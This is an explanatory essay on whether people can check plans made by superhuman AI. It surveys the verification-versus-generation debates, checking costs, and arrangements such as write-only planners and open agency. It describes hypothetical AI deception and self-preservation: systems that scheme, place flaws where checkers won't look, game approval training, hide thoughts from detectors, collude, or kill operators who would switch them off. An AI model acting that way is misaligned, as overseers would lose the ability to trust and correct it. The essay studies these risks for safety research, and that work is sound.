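# Can humans understand and verify the plans of superhuman AI, and what does checking cost in time?

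## What it means to check a plan you could not have made

AI systems now produce proofs, drug candidates and engineering designs, including some that the people who asked for them could not have made themselves. Someone still has to decide whether to act on these results. That decision interests AI safety researchers, who worry about systems more capable than their overseers, and philosophers and working scientists, who worry that science will accumulate correct results that no one can explain.

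Suppose a laboratory wants a fusion reactor that runs steadily and cheaply. Its physicists think they are thirty years from a design. They give the problem to an AI system, and a week later they have four thousand pages: drawings, materials, control software and an operating schedule. They can follow the chapters on cooling but not the one on the magnetic field, which relies on a method none of them has seen before. They cannot find anything wrong with that chapter either. Building the reactor would cost billions, and a serious design mistake might hurt people. Should they build it?

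The reactor design is a *plan*, meaning any output of an AI system that people would act on or build from, such as a proof, a treatment protocol or a course of action. *Generation* means producing a plan. *Verification*, or checking, means establishing that a plan meets a stated requirement, whether or not anyone knows why it does. The *specification* is the exact statement of what the plan must achieve and what it must avoid. *Understanding* a plan means being able to explain why it works, predict what happens if a part changes, and notice when it would fail.

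No single engineer understands the whole of an ordinary power station, so it makes sense to ask whether a group understands a plan. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, define understanding as a grasp that is divided among the members of a community, which shows it by explaining, predicting and contesting claims. They also require the community to keep the skills to do the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

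Checking a plan can only catch problems that the specification covers. If the physicists specify a power output and a maximum wall temperature but forget radioactive dust, a design can pass every check and still be a disaster. For some plans, nobody can write the specification. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that respond to their surroundings. It argues that automated checks need someone to state the expected behaviour in advance, and that for these agents people can at best measure average performance.

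### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long been able to check that a drug works without knowing how it works. They first gave patients paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) in 1887, and it is probably the drug they prescribe most often for children. Its package insert, quoted in *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, still describes the precise mechanism as "not established". Even so, a parent can see a child's fever go down, and a controlled trial can confirm the effect more reliably by testing the drug against a placebo in many children.

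American regulation makes the same distinction. Under the eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, a federal rule for older prescription drugs, manufacturers must normally support each listed use with adequate and well-controlled studies. If it isn't known how the drug works, they can still list the use, but they must state on the label that this information is lacking.

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, shows the consequences of that ignorance. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, recounts how John Cade tried it on about a dozen patients with mania because of a theory about uric acid. The theory was false, but the drug turned out to be useful. Mogens Schou, in Denmark, later determined by measurement the range of blood levels within which doctors could give it safely. But after seven decades of research into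 the mechanism, Belmaker writes, doctors still have no laboratory test that predicts who will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design an improved version. Cardiologists had also recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and a wave of deaths from lithium poisoning followed. The good results in a dozen manic patients did not show what unmonitored doses would do to people with failing hearts.

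Cade's case also counts against treating an explanation that comes with a plan as evidence for the plan. His explanation was wrong and had no bearing on whether the drug worked.

### Four grounds for accepting a plan

Back in the laboratory, the physicists could say yes to the reactor on four different grounds. In practice they would probably mix them.

The quickest check is **trust in the source**. If the same AI system has produced two hundred sound designs, the next one may be sound too. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation does some of both. Trusting the source means judging only the process, so nobody has to read the design. A good record makes careless and frequent kinds of error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether this design resembles the previous two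 hundred, and a reactor built on an unfamiliar method may well not. Heidari and Mohseni deliberately assume an AI system more accurate than human researchers, and argue that even then its past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate in a new domain or that it pursues human ends. Confirming those things requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the system being examined.

With an **outcome check**, people try the plan, or part of it, and observe the result. Drug trials are outcome checks, and so are games of chess. Strong players often cannot say why a chess engine prefers one move to another, and, as *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes, they trust the move because the engine wins. Chess is unusually easy to check this way because a game ends within hours with a result that nobody disputes, a loss does no harm, and anyone can play ten thousand more. An outcome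 check rules out failure only under the conditions people tried and for as long as they watched. It does not rule out failures that are rare, develop slowly, or appear only at full scale. Concern about what long-term lithium does to the kidneys, for example, has been growing decades after the drug came into use. Similarly, the physicists can learn a lot from building a small reactor, but not how the large one ages.

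Some plans allow a **certificate checked by machine**. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. This rules out logical gaps far more firmly than a human reader could, and it works on arguments that no human reader could finish. In November 2026, the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the mathematician who released the proof admitted he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Such a certificate doesn't establish whether the formal statement captures what people meant, or whether its assumptions hold in the world. A certificate for the reactor's control software would apply to a mathematical model of the plasma, which the real plasma might not follow.

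That is why the method suits some fields much better than others. The strongest claims of autonomous discovery so far have come from mathematics and computation, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) attributes this to machines being able to check results there, which they cannot do in physics, chemistry or biology. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Michael G., 2026) describes a system that extends the method to scientific arguments. A language model proposes the starting assumptions, a human scientist reviews them, and Lean checks everything built on them, so a human still has to read the assumptions but no longer the logic.

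Finally, the physicists could wait for **human understanding**. It can catch problems that the other three miss, because people who know why the field has that shape can ask what happens if a magnet drifts by a millimetre, and may notice that the specification leaves out dust. It is not infallible, as Cade's uric acid shows, and people can feel they understand something when they don't. It is also by far the slowest of the four, and it may not be possible. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out that AI systems doing science have no built-in reason to stay within the concepts that human scientists already use. Results outside those concepts could go unread among more output than any institution can process.

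The physicists start with a chapter in which they can find no mistake, but that does not mean they understand it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to grade AI answers that no human can assess as a whole. Critics allege specific errors, and people rule on each allegation. If an allegation holds up, the answer is wrong. If none does, the answer has survived scrutiny by those critics, within that budget of effort, but has not been shown to be correct.

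### Why an AI system is not just another expert

People often accept plans they don't understand. A hospital director doesn't understand the surgeon's technique, and physicists rely on metallurgists. Why should a plan from an AI system be different?

Part of Heidari and Mohseni's reply is that when the director defers to the surgeon, somebody in the community still understands the operation, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands the plan, there is nobody to question. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) considers the objection that humans cannot fully explain their own reasoning either. It answers that human experts work under pressures that keep their explanations roughly honest, because those who give unreliable ones lose credibility and colleagues can expel those who commit misconduct. An AI system has no career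 to lose, and asking it for its reasons may not help much, because the reasons it gives need not be the ones that produced the answer. *Research with AI Agents* cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which language models followed social biases and left them out of their written reasoning.

A plan can also be hard to check because of how it was made. An AI system may search through far more options than the checker can imagine. Human reviewers rely heavily on knowing how things of a certain kind usually go wrong, and a plan from far outside the usual range can go wrong in ways nobody knows to look for. *Superalignment* (2024), a Situational Awareness essay by a researcher who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human reviewer asked whether the code contains a security backdoor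 would not know.

Developers may also have trained the system to produce what checkers approve. In *training on human approval* (technically, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), people rate a system's outputs and developers adjust the system to produce more of the kinds rated highly. This works well while the raters can tell good from bad. When they can't, they reward whatever looks good to them. Cold Takes' 2022 essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* says that if people are confused about a question, they will reward the wrong answer and so train deceptive behaviour without meaning to. Such training weakens the physicists' best piece of evidence, which is that the design looks right to experts. The experts' approval would mean more if the process that produced the design had not been tuned to win it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*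 (2026) says that generation produces plausible output, which verification then has to test for reliability.

The system may also have aims of its own. Cold Takes uses "aim" to mean a state of the world that a system calculates and plans toward, as a chess program does toward checkmate. Having an aim in this sense does not require feelings or a will. An AI system is *misaligned* when it works toward ends its developers did not intend. The essay borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a vast company and has to hire an adult to run it, without any references. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who will please the child in the short run, and some are schemers who want the money, but they all interview well.

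Misalignment matters for checking because it changes where the errors are likely to be. Honest mistakes occur regardless of where the checks are, so more checking catches more of them. A scheming system that could predict the checks would put its flaws where nobody looks, and it might behave well in the small reactor because that is only a test. How likely this is remains disputed, and the Cold Takes essay objects to great confidence on either side. The laboratory cannot settle the question by reading the four thousand pages, but it can identify which grounds for accepting the plan are weakened most. Trust in the source is mostly lost if the source might be scheming. A machine-checked proof is hardly weakened, provided that people have read the statement it proves and that the checker is sound, because the logic holds whoever wrote it.

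### The dilemma

Checking that is deep enough to be safe may be too slow to be used.

The physicists went to an AI system to save thirty years. If they need twenty-five years to understand its answer, they save only five, and a less careful laboratory may have built the reactor by then. If they build it without understanding it, relying on a small prototype and a good track record, the reactor may have flaws that the prototype could not reveal. A milder form of this problem already exists. Michael G. writes that a human researcher has to re-derive a language model's scientific result before anyone can rely on it, and that the effort this takes, rather than the ability to generate results, now limits AI-assisted research. People may also have to repeat this work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* notes that each new reader who wants to verify an argument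 must reconstruct it.

Heidari and Mohseni want humans to go on understanding science, but they take seriously the objection that if AI-driven research could cure a disease years sooner, people would die because society insisted on human-led research. Their main reply is that a treatment can be used before anyone can explain it, as general anaesthesia was for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. A treatment that an AI system finds could go into use once trials support it, labelled as verified but not yet understood, while researchers work on the explanation. They concede that this would still slow discovery somewhat, because researchers explaining results that already work would have less time to find new ones.

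That seems about right for drugs, because doctors can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers first and stop if they fall ill. Some plans have no small-scale test. For example, a scheme for keeping a very capable AI system safe may get its first real trial only when someone relies on it.

Competition makes the slow option harder to choose. Cold Takes contrasts a system trained to write the code that a particular human would write with one trained to write whatever code achieves the goal. The first should be safer and easier to follow, but the author guesses that people will get more done, faster, with the second. *Superalignment* imagines a more extreme case, in which AI progresses very rapidly, rivals are close behind, and people have almost no time to make good decisions.

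How serious the dilemma is depends on the plan. If a laboratory asked for a proof and was sure it had stated the theorem correctly, a proof assistant could check the proof without anyone there understanding a line of it. A laboratory that asked for a reactor could not check most of the plan's four thousand pages this way. The dilemma would matter little if checking a plan were always much faster than making one, but people disagree about whether it is faster, and for which kinds of plan.

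## Is checking a plan easier than making it?

Much of the later argument goes back to two researchers who gave opposite answers in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

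### The pivotal act and the air conditioner

Yudkowsky's thirtieth point is that no AI system can give people a plan for a *pivotal act* that they can check before they use it. A pivotal act is something drastic enough to end the danger from AI, such as making it impossible for anyone else to build a dangerous system. Yudkowsky argues that if the plan relied only on what people already knew, they could carry it out today without the system. The plan must therefore rely on something they don't know, if only that this sequence of actions leads to that result, and without that knowledge they can't work out everything the sequence will do. He adds that a system whose plans you could fully foresee would have to be much weaker than humans in that field, since you couldn't fully foresee the plans of even a human of your own intelligence who was trying to fool you.

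He compares the situation to showing an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study a correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics they don't know.

The comparison also shows a gap in the argument. If somebody supplied the parts and the electricity, those people could switch the machine on and feel it cool the room, but they wouldn't know whether the fluid in the pipes is poisonous, and they would have no reason to ask. Yudkowsky has a strong case that people can't foresee *all* the effects of a superhuman plan, but checking a plan usually means confirming only that it meets a stated requirement. His conclusion follows when the requirement includes "and does nothing terrible", because that is a claim about all the effects, and a plan powerful enough to remake the world would need that clause.

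Christiano calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He cites experience of research and development, where he thinks "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives this only one sentence, and warns that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, but other items on his list partly supply the missing argument. He doesn't think anyone needs a single pivotal act. He expects AI systems to become useful gradually, by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes, well before they are catastrophically dangerous. People would then be checking a long run of fairly ordinary research results, and could learn from the ones that failed. He accepts that some critical attempt will have to work the first time, but thinks people can learn something before then.

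So the two are largely talking about different plans. If Christiano is right about how AI will develop, most of the plans that matter will be modest enough to check, at least for a while. That period may be short, because he also thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one contributor thinks the difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet significantly more competent than people.

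### A program that stops

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputed the general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). His example is a computer program that *halts*, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and then stops. But no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

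The University of Washington's *Halting Problem* explains on one lecture slide why no tester can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose someone claims to have such a tester. You write a program that runs the tester on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. If the tester answers "halts", your program loops forever. If it answers "runs forever", your program stops. The tester is wrong either way, which contradicts the claim. Writing a program that halts is therefore easier than checking for halting in general, since the first is trivial and no method can do the second for every program.

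Christiano replied in the comments under Wentworth's post that a checker only needs to recognise some good solutions, not judge every possible one. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and hard to decide whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but a customer who receives that pile can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, if Christiano asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, which stops only if arithmetic is inconsistent, he can say "try again". Another commenter suggested accepting only programs without loops or recursion, since those obviously halt.

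Wentworth answered that this works against a careless programmer but may not work against an adversary, who would look for programs that only seem clear to the checker. He raised the same objection to Christiano's everyday examples, such as reviewing a scientific paper. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, Wentworth wrote, because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either. He said that delegating work requires a meaningful probability of catching a cheat, not certainty.

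Whether imperfect checking is good enough depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. A meaningful chance of being caught keeps most accountants honest because they fear prison, and the frauds that get through do limited damage. A similar chance of catching a bad plan is much less reassuring if people can't undo the plan.

They also argued about security. Wentworth thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, since the defender has to search all of it for a flaw the attacker could have hidden anywhere. But he said that once somebody finds the flaw and says where it is, checking that claim is usually easy. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly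 after someone pointed them out. AI systems could point out such flaws. This is the idea behind debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

Wentworth wasn't reassured by the shortage of counterexamples, because if there were flaws that people can't recognise even when shown them, people would mostly fail to recognise the counterexamples too. He mentioned juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though they hear each lawyer attack the other's case. A commenter replied that jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria. Christiano thought researchers could use software to test whether people recognise flaws when shown them, because software has a ground truth. Someone who can't convince you that a vulnerability exists can prove it by attacking the system.

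A reader of the exchange raised what seems to me the harder problem for Christiano. Suppose an AI system reports a flaw, people fix it, and the system reports another. To know when to stop, people need to know that no flaws remain. Each report may be easy to confirm, but confirming flaws, however many, doesn't establish that none are left.

### Certificates

Many people get the intuition that checking is easier from P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science about questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Does this Sudoku puzzle have a solution?" A filled-in grid is a *certificate* for the answer yes, because anyone can confirm that it works by checking the rows, columns and boxes.

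Stanford University lecture slides define a *verifier* for a property as a procedure *V* that always finishes, and for which an object *w* has the property if and only if *V* accepts the pair (*w*, *c*) for some certificate *c*. If *V* accepts, *w* certainly has the property, but you learn very little if *V* doesn't accept. With a puzzle, for example, there may be no solution, or you may have been given the wrong grid.

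NP is the class of questions for which every yes answer has a short certificate that is quick to check. "Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer that quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that for some questions, finding the answer is much harder than checking it.

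That result is worth hoping for, but it doesn't support a general rule. Wentworth points out that NP contains only questions whose answers are easy to check. So the lesson is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", which he calls rather less impressive.

How hard a plan is to check depends a lot on whether its maker supplies a certificate. One commenter gave the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. You can make an enormous one by multiplying two large primes, but a stranger who sees only the product would have to factor it to check. If you also hand over the two primes, checking is easy. Even the halting program has a certificate of a kind. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, explains that the programmer can state the number of steps after which the program stops, and the checker can run it for that many steps.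 But the number might be so large that nobody could finish the run.

Another commenter noted that, in one sense, checking can't be harder than solving, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. This doesn't help people checking a superhuman plan, who went to the AI system because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

NP also requires certificates only for yes answers. For "this code has a security hole", the hole itself is the certificate. "This code has no security hole" is a claim about every possible attack, and nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for claims of that form. A commenter on Wentworth's post put "this plan contains no hidden dangerous message" in the same group. Deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world might be harder still. It resembles asking whether a chess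 opening wins against every defence, where each reply by the opponent opens another set of replies to examine. This difference helps explain why Christiano's best examples involve people recognising flaws, while Wentworth's involve people trying to establish that there are none.

The system that produces a plan can sometimes also do the hard part of checking it. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking statements supplied by someone else. They treat finding as the harder task, although both are subject to a version of Rice's theorem, which says that no single method can decide every interesting question about what programs do. People who commission code from an AI system can therefore ask for the statements and their proofs along with it, and refuse code that comes without them.

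### Fridges and keyboards

All of this applies only once somebody has stated the question exactly, and for most plans nobody has. Wentworth discusses such cases in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he tries to trace most of his disagreement with Christiano to one belief about how easy it is to verify solutions.

Wentworth looks around his house at things he has bought, including a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He writes that if he researched any one of them deeply, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. A commenter objected that he could tell whether a chair was comfortable by sitting in it, though he couldn't build one. Wentworth meant problems that appear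 more slowly, like the sore neck he got at his desk over the years before he realised how badly the furniture and screen were placed.

He expects AI-made safety research to go the same way. People would accept work that is bad in respects they didn't know to examine.

The best reply in the comments is that Wentworth disputes a different claim from the one Christiano's side makes. He argues that checking isn't easy, while they hold that it's easier than making. A fridge with hidden faults counts against Christiano only if building a better fridge would be less work than noticing the faults, and for nearly everyone it wouldn't be. Another commenter, who also rejected the post's account of Christiano, said he doesn't think verification is generally easy and gave judging job candidates as an example of a hard problem.

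The correction is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem for the laboratory with the fusion reactor. If a design is easier to check than to make, that is a good reason to get it from somebody else, but not a sufficient reason to build it. If checking the reactor design took twenty-five years and designing one took thirty, the physicists would save some work, but they would still have to wait twenty-five years before they could rely on the design.

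Wentworth argues that one property is enough to block the delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI system. His opponent in that thread answered that deception takes many forms, and that people can detect some of them and use what they learn from the simple ones to study the rest. That would provide evidence about how often a training method produces deceptive systems, but it wouldn't show that a particular system isn't deceptive.

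The fridge example also shows what it means for a question not to be formal. Wentworth says he couldn't check a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him, given his long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. A commenter explained why complexity theory doesn't help here. If Wentworth could write down a function that gave each fridge a score, the problem would be trivial, since he could score every fridge in the shop and buy the best. He has enough computing power to do that, but he doesn't have the function. Whether a plan has good consequences isn't a formal question either, until someone specifies which consequences count, over what period and for whom.

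Even when people can write a specification, doing so may take a lot of work. In the 2024 discussion, Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor who sends back a large chunk of code. Formal verification tools could in principle prove that the code does what he wants, but he thinks stating what he wants in their language takes at least as much work as writing the code. That is no longer true everywhere. Lean (2026) reports on Microsoft engineers who are rewriting SymCrypt, the company's core cryptographic library, and proving the new code correct as they go. One of them, Son Ho, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Cryptography is a favourable case because published standards state exactly what an algorithm should compute. The same report describes a Google team working on a risky kind of code whose safety conditions exist only in programmers' written comments, so somebody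 has to write the specification before anyone can prove anything.

### How often an accepted plan is sound

If people have a good check, how far should they trust a plan that passes it? The figures here are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 plans, of which 100 are sound and 9,900 are unsound. A checker accepts 95% of the sound plans, or 95, and 2% of the unsound ones, or 198. Only about 32% of the 293 accepted plans are sound, even though the checker is rarely wrong about any given plan, because the system produced far more unsound plans than sound ones.

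A second checker with the same error rates could review the plans the first one accepted. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it accepts about 90 of the 95 sound plans and 4 of the 198 unsound ones, so 96% of the plans it accepts are sound. But the two checkers may share blind spots, perhaps because they went to the same university. If the second checker accepts half of the 198 unsound plans, 99 remain, and only 48% of the accepted plans are sound.

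| Checking | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One check | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Two checks, half the errors shared | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Before any check, the odds that a plan is sound are 1 to 99. Passing a check multiplies those odds by the rate at which sound plans pass divided by the rate at which unsound plans pass, here 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5. Passing an independent second check multiplies them by 47.5 again. If the second check misses half of the unsound plans that the first one missed, passing it multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. Adding reviewers who think alike is therefore a poor use of human checking time.

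The starting odds that a plan is sound matter just as much. If half of the system's plans were sound, one check would leave about 98% of the accepted plans sound. A good track record and a check together therefore justify more confidence than either alone, provided that the record applies to the new plan.

Christiano's "try again" also looks good by this measure. A checker who rejects everything that is at all unclear might accept just 30% of the sound plans but only 0.1% of the unsound ones. She would reject 70 sound plans and accept 30, along with about 10 unsound ones. Three quarters of the plans she accepts would be sound, compared with a third for the more generous checker. If the AI system can produce another plan in an hour, losing 70 sound ones does little harm.

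### Plans selected for passing

The calculation assumes that unsound plans pass the check by accident. A generator that searches for plans that pass will break that assumption, even without intent to deceive.

Suppose the AI system can predict the verdicts of the check that accepts 2% of unsound plans. If the system drafts 35 unsound plans in private, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or slightly more than 50%. With 200 drafts, the chance is 98%. The system then submits only drafts that will pass, so the human checkers accept every plan they see, even if they repeat the same check.

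Checking becomes less reliable if developers train the system on the checkers' verdicts, as they do in training on human approval. Suppose that after training, all of the sound plans and half of the unsound ones pass. If one plan in 100 is still sound, only about 2% of accepted plans are sound, so the check is almost useless. Training might also make more of the plans sound, which would help. Which effect is larger depends on whether it is easier for the system to learn to solve the problem or to learn what checkers overlook. For very hard problems, I would worry that it is easier to learn what checkers overlook.

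Yudkowsky makes the same point about tools for reading an AI system's internal reasoning. He argues that training a system against a detector of dangerous thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

Training against a check is harmless when the check covers everything people want. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives Sudoku as a task that is much easier to verify than to solve, and connects such tasks with the recent success of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for outputs that score well. A system trained on Sudoku can't learn to fool the checker, because any grid that satisfies all the rules is a solution. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though people can quickly see whether it works properly. That quick check doesn't show whether the site leaks passwords,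 so a system rewarded for sites that seem to work has no incentive to prevent leaks.

A partial remedy is to keep one check out of training and hide its verdicts from the system that generates the plans. That check keeps its original error rate as long as the system can't predict it. Each time people reject a plan and ask for another, the check becomes slightly less secret, because the system can work out from the rejections what they are looking for.

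### What makes a plan checkable

Whether checking a plan is easier than making it seems to depend more on the plan than on any general law. A clear specification helps most, which is why a Sudoku solution is easier to check than a fridge. People can sometimes get a clear specification by asking for something narrower. "A reactor that produces this much power, with walls below this temperature and no more than this much radioactive dust" is a narrower request than "a good reactor", and engineers can test every part of it.

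Checking a plan is also easier when people can check its parts separately, but the plan can still be bad even if each part is good. One programmer in the comments under Wentworth's 2024 post says he can review a colleague's finished piece of code much faster than he could have written it. But he often can't tell whether it was the right piece to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and he is even less sure whether the project is right for the company. It can be just as hard to trace a failure back to the part that caused it. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. The product launches and fails, and the worker who made a backup connector can't tell whether his part was to blame.

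Fast feedback would help that worker, because he could test the connector, change it and test again. Christiano expects early AI systems to learn on small tasks like this and then combine what they have learned to carry out large projects. That makes the pieces easier to check, but faults in the complete project may still take years to appear.

Finally, people need to be free to refuse plans they can't check. Many websites won't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. As a commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post explains, they instead accept a much simpler format that lets visitors do far less damage. The physicists could similarly ask for a reactor that uses only magnetic methods they already know. They might get a larger and more expensive machine, or the AI system might find that no such reactor works. In that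 case they would be back with a plan they can't check, and asking the system to try again would no longer help.

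## Proposals that depend on people understanding the plan

If the physicists can't check the design they have, they could ask the AI system for something different. Researchers have proposed several arrangements in which a very capable system does most of the thinking and people stay in control by understanding some part of the work. The proposals differ mainly in which part people understand.

### An AI system that only writes plans

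In the most obvious arrangement, the system can only write. It can't send email, spend money or run the laboratory's machines. It delivers its four thousand pages, and the physicists read them and decide whether to build.

In a September 2021 argument with Yudkowsky on Discord, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the more hopeful of the two, asked about a system that makes much better plans than people can but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. If the system designed molecular machines, a laboratory that makes proteins would produce the same molecules whether the system sent it the DNA sequences directly or a person read them off the screen and retyped them into an email.

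Someone who retypes a DNA sequence learns nothing about what it does, so they add no safety. A reader helps only if they would notice a bad plan and refuse it. Physicists reviewing a reactor plan would notice if it had no cooling, but they might miss a flaw in the chapter on the magnetic field.

Yudkowsky also replied that the danger lies in the search that produced the plan. The system has to search possible courses of action for one whose result scores well by some measure, and he asked what that measure was. If developers trained the system on people's approval of its plans, it would search for plans that people approve. Ngo had predicted that answer, but Yudkowsky said a problem would remain even if developers got exactly the measure they asked for. He imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or goals. But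 if its operators would otherwise have switched it off, it might emit instructions for something that kills them, because their deaths would lead to more paperclips. A strong enough search for paperclips would find the same instructions.

Ngo suggested several ways around this, including a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce a system concerned only with imaginary cases, and he pointed out that a plan that would kill its readers in an imaginary laboratory might also kill them in a real one. Anyone could also make it plan for the real world by describing the real world to it.

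Ngo then suggested that the system deliver only a short outline, which would leave less room for tricks. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that prints an outline telling Ngo to go and save the world. Such an outline is useless because anyone could have written it. To find an outline that people couldn't have written, the system would have to understand many complicated things and navigate them accurately. The outline would be dangerous if the system was aiming for a slightly different outcome from the one people wanted.

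Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, the share would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing them.

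How convincing this is depends on the kind of plan. Engineers who have seen thousands of bridges might catch a plot hidden in a bridge design even if the system spent 1% of its effort on hiding it, but almost nothing would stop a plot hidden in a new kind of molecular machine. Ngo said he was talking about systems that could plan and do research beyond humanity's abilities, but not at the limit of what is possible. Yudkowsky thought that any plan big enough to end the danger from AI would need a system noticeably better than humans at molecular engineering. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo later supported his side by noting that AI systems had solved chess and other "grand challenges" with far less general ability than people had expected. Yudkowsky accepted that a narrow system might be enough for molecular engineering too, as AlphaFold 2 was for predicting the shapes of proteins.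 He considered this one of the more plausible miracles, but didn't expect it.

Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research at once. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considered science much harder because people have to follow and judge the results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky said that was one factor. Another was that a system that does science must form hypotheses about the real world and often design experiments, which is a kind of planning.

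Writing a plan down gives people time before they act on it, though it doesn't make the plan safe. The physicists can show the design to a rival laboratory, build the cooling system first, or decide not to build the reactor. If they had let the system build it, they might have learned of the flaw only when the magnets came on. To use that time well, they need to understand the plan's effects before they take the first step they can't undo.

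### Rival plans and rival critics

In Eric Drexler's *open agency* model, separate AI systems set the goals, make the plans and carry them out, while people make the choices. Drexler objects to picturing AI as one system that does all three jobs and plans in private.

The physicists would give their goal and budget for the reactor to several different generative models and get perhaps twenty designs. Other systems would compare the designs and look for faults, and the physicists would use those criticisms to choose one. A third group of systems would then carry out the work in limited pieces, each with its own schedule and budget. Others would monitor the results, and the physicists would revise the plan as they went. Drexler stresses that this divides up roles without limiting ability, so an arbitrarily capable model could do any of these jobs. He thinks a single agent is fine for driving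 a car or playing a board game.

Instead of following the whole calculation of the magnetic field, the physicists would only have to understand the disagreement about it well enough to prefer one design, and they could reconsider after each stage of the work. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to existing institutions, which can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything.

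In a space programme, somebody understands the heat shield and somebody else understands the guidance computer, and other people can question them, as with Heidari and Mohseni's surgeon. An open agency, however, might have parts that only AI systems can follow. The physicists would then rely on the critics' judgement to choose a design, so they would need to know how reliable the critics are.

AI critics are much less useful if they make the same mistakes as the planners. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* addresses the risk of collusion by arguing that it requires cooperation toward a shared improper goal, while this arrangement gives the systems opposing roles, different training and few ways to communicate. That is a reasonable answer to collusion, but critics that learned physics from the same papers as the planners could share their blind spots without colluding. Researchers have run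 debate experiments to test whether weaker judges do better after hearing AI systems criticise each other.

Another objection is that the hard part can't be divided up. Either the planning systems are too weak to design the reactor, or one of them is strong enough to raise all of Yudkowsky's worries by itself. Drexler doesn't rely on weak planners, but argues that separate roles, small steps and visible plans make imperfect safety methods work better and failures less catastrophic. That seems right for a reactor that a laboratory can build in stages, but these measures help much less with a plan that does most of its harm at the first step.

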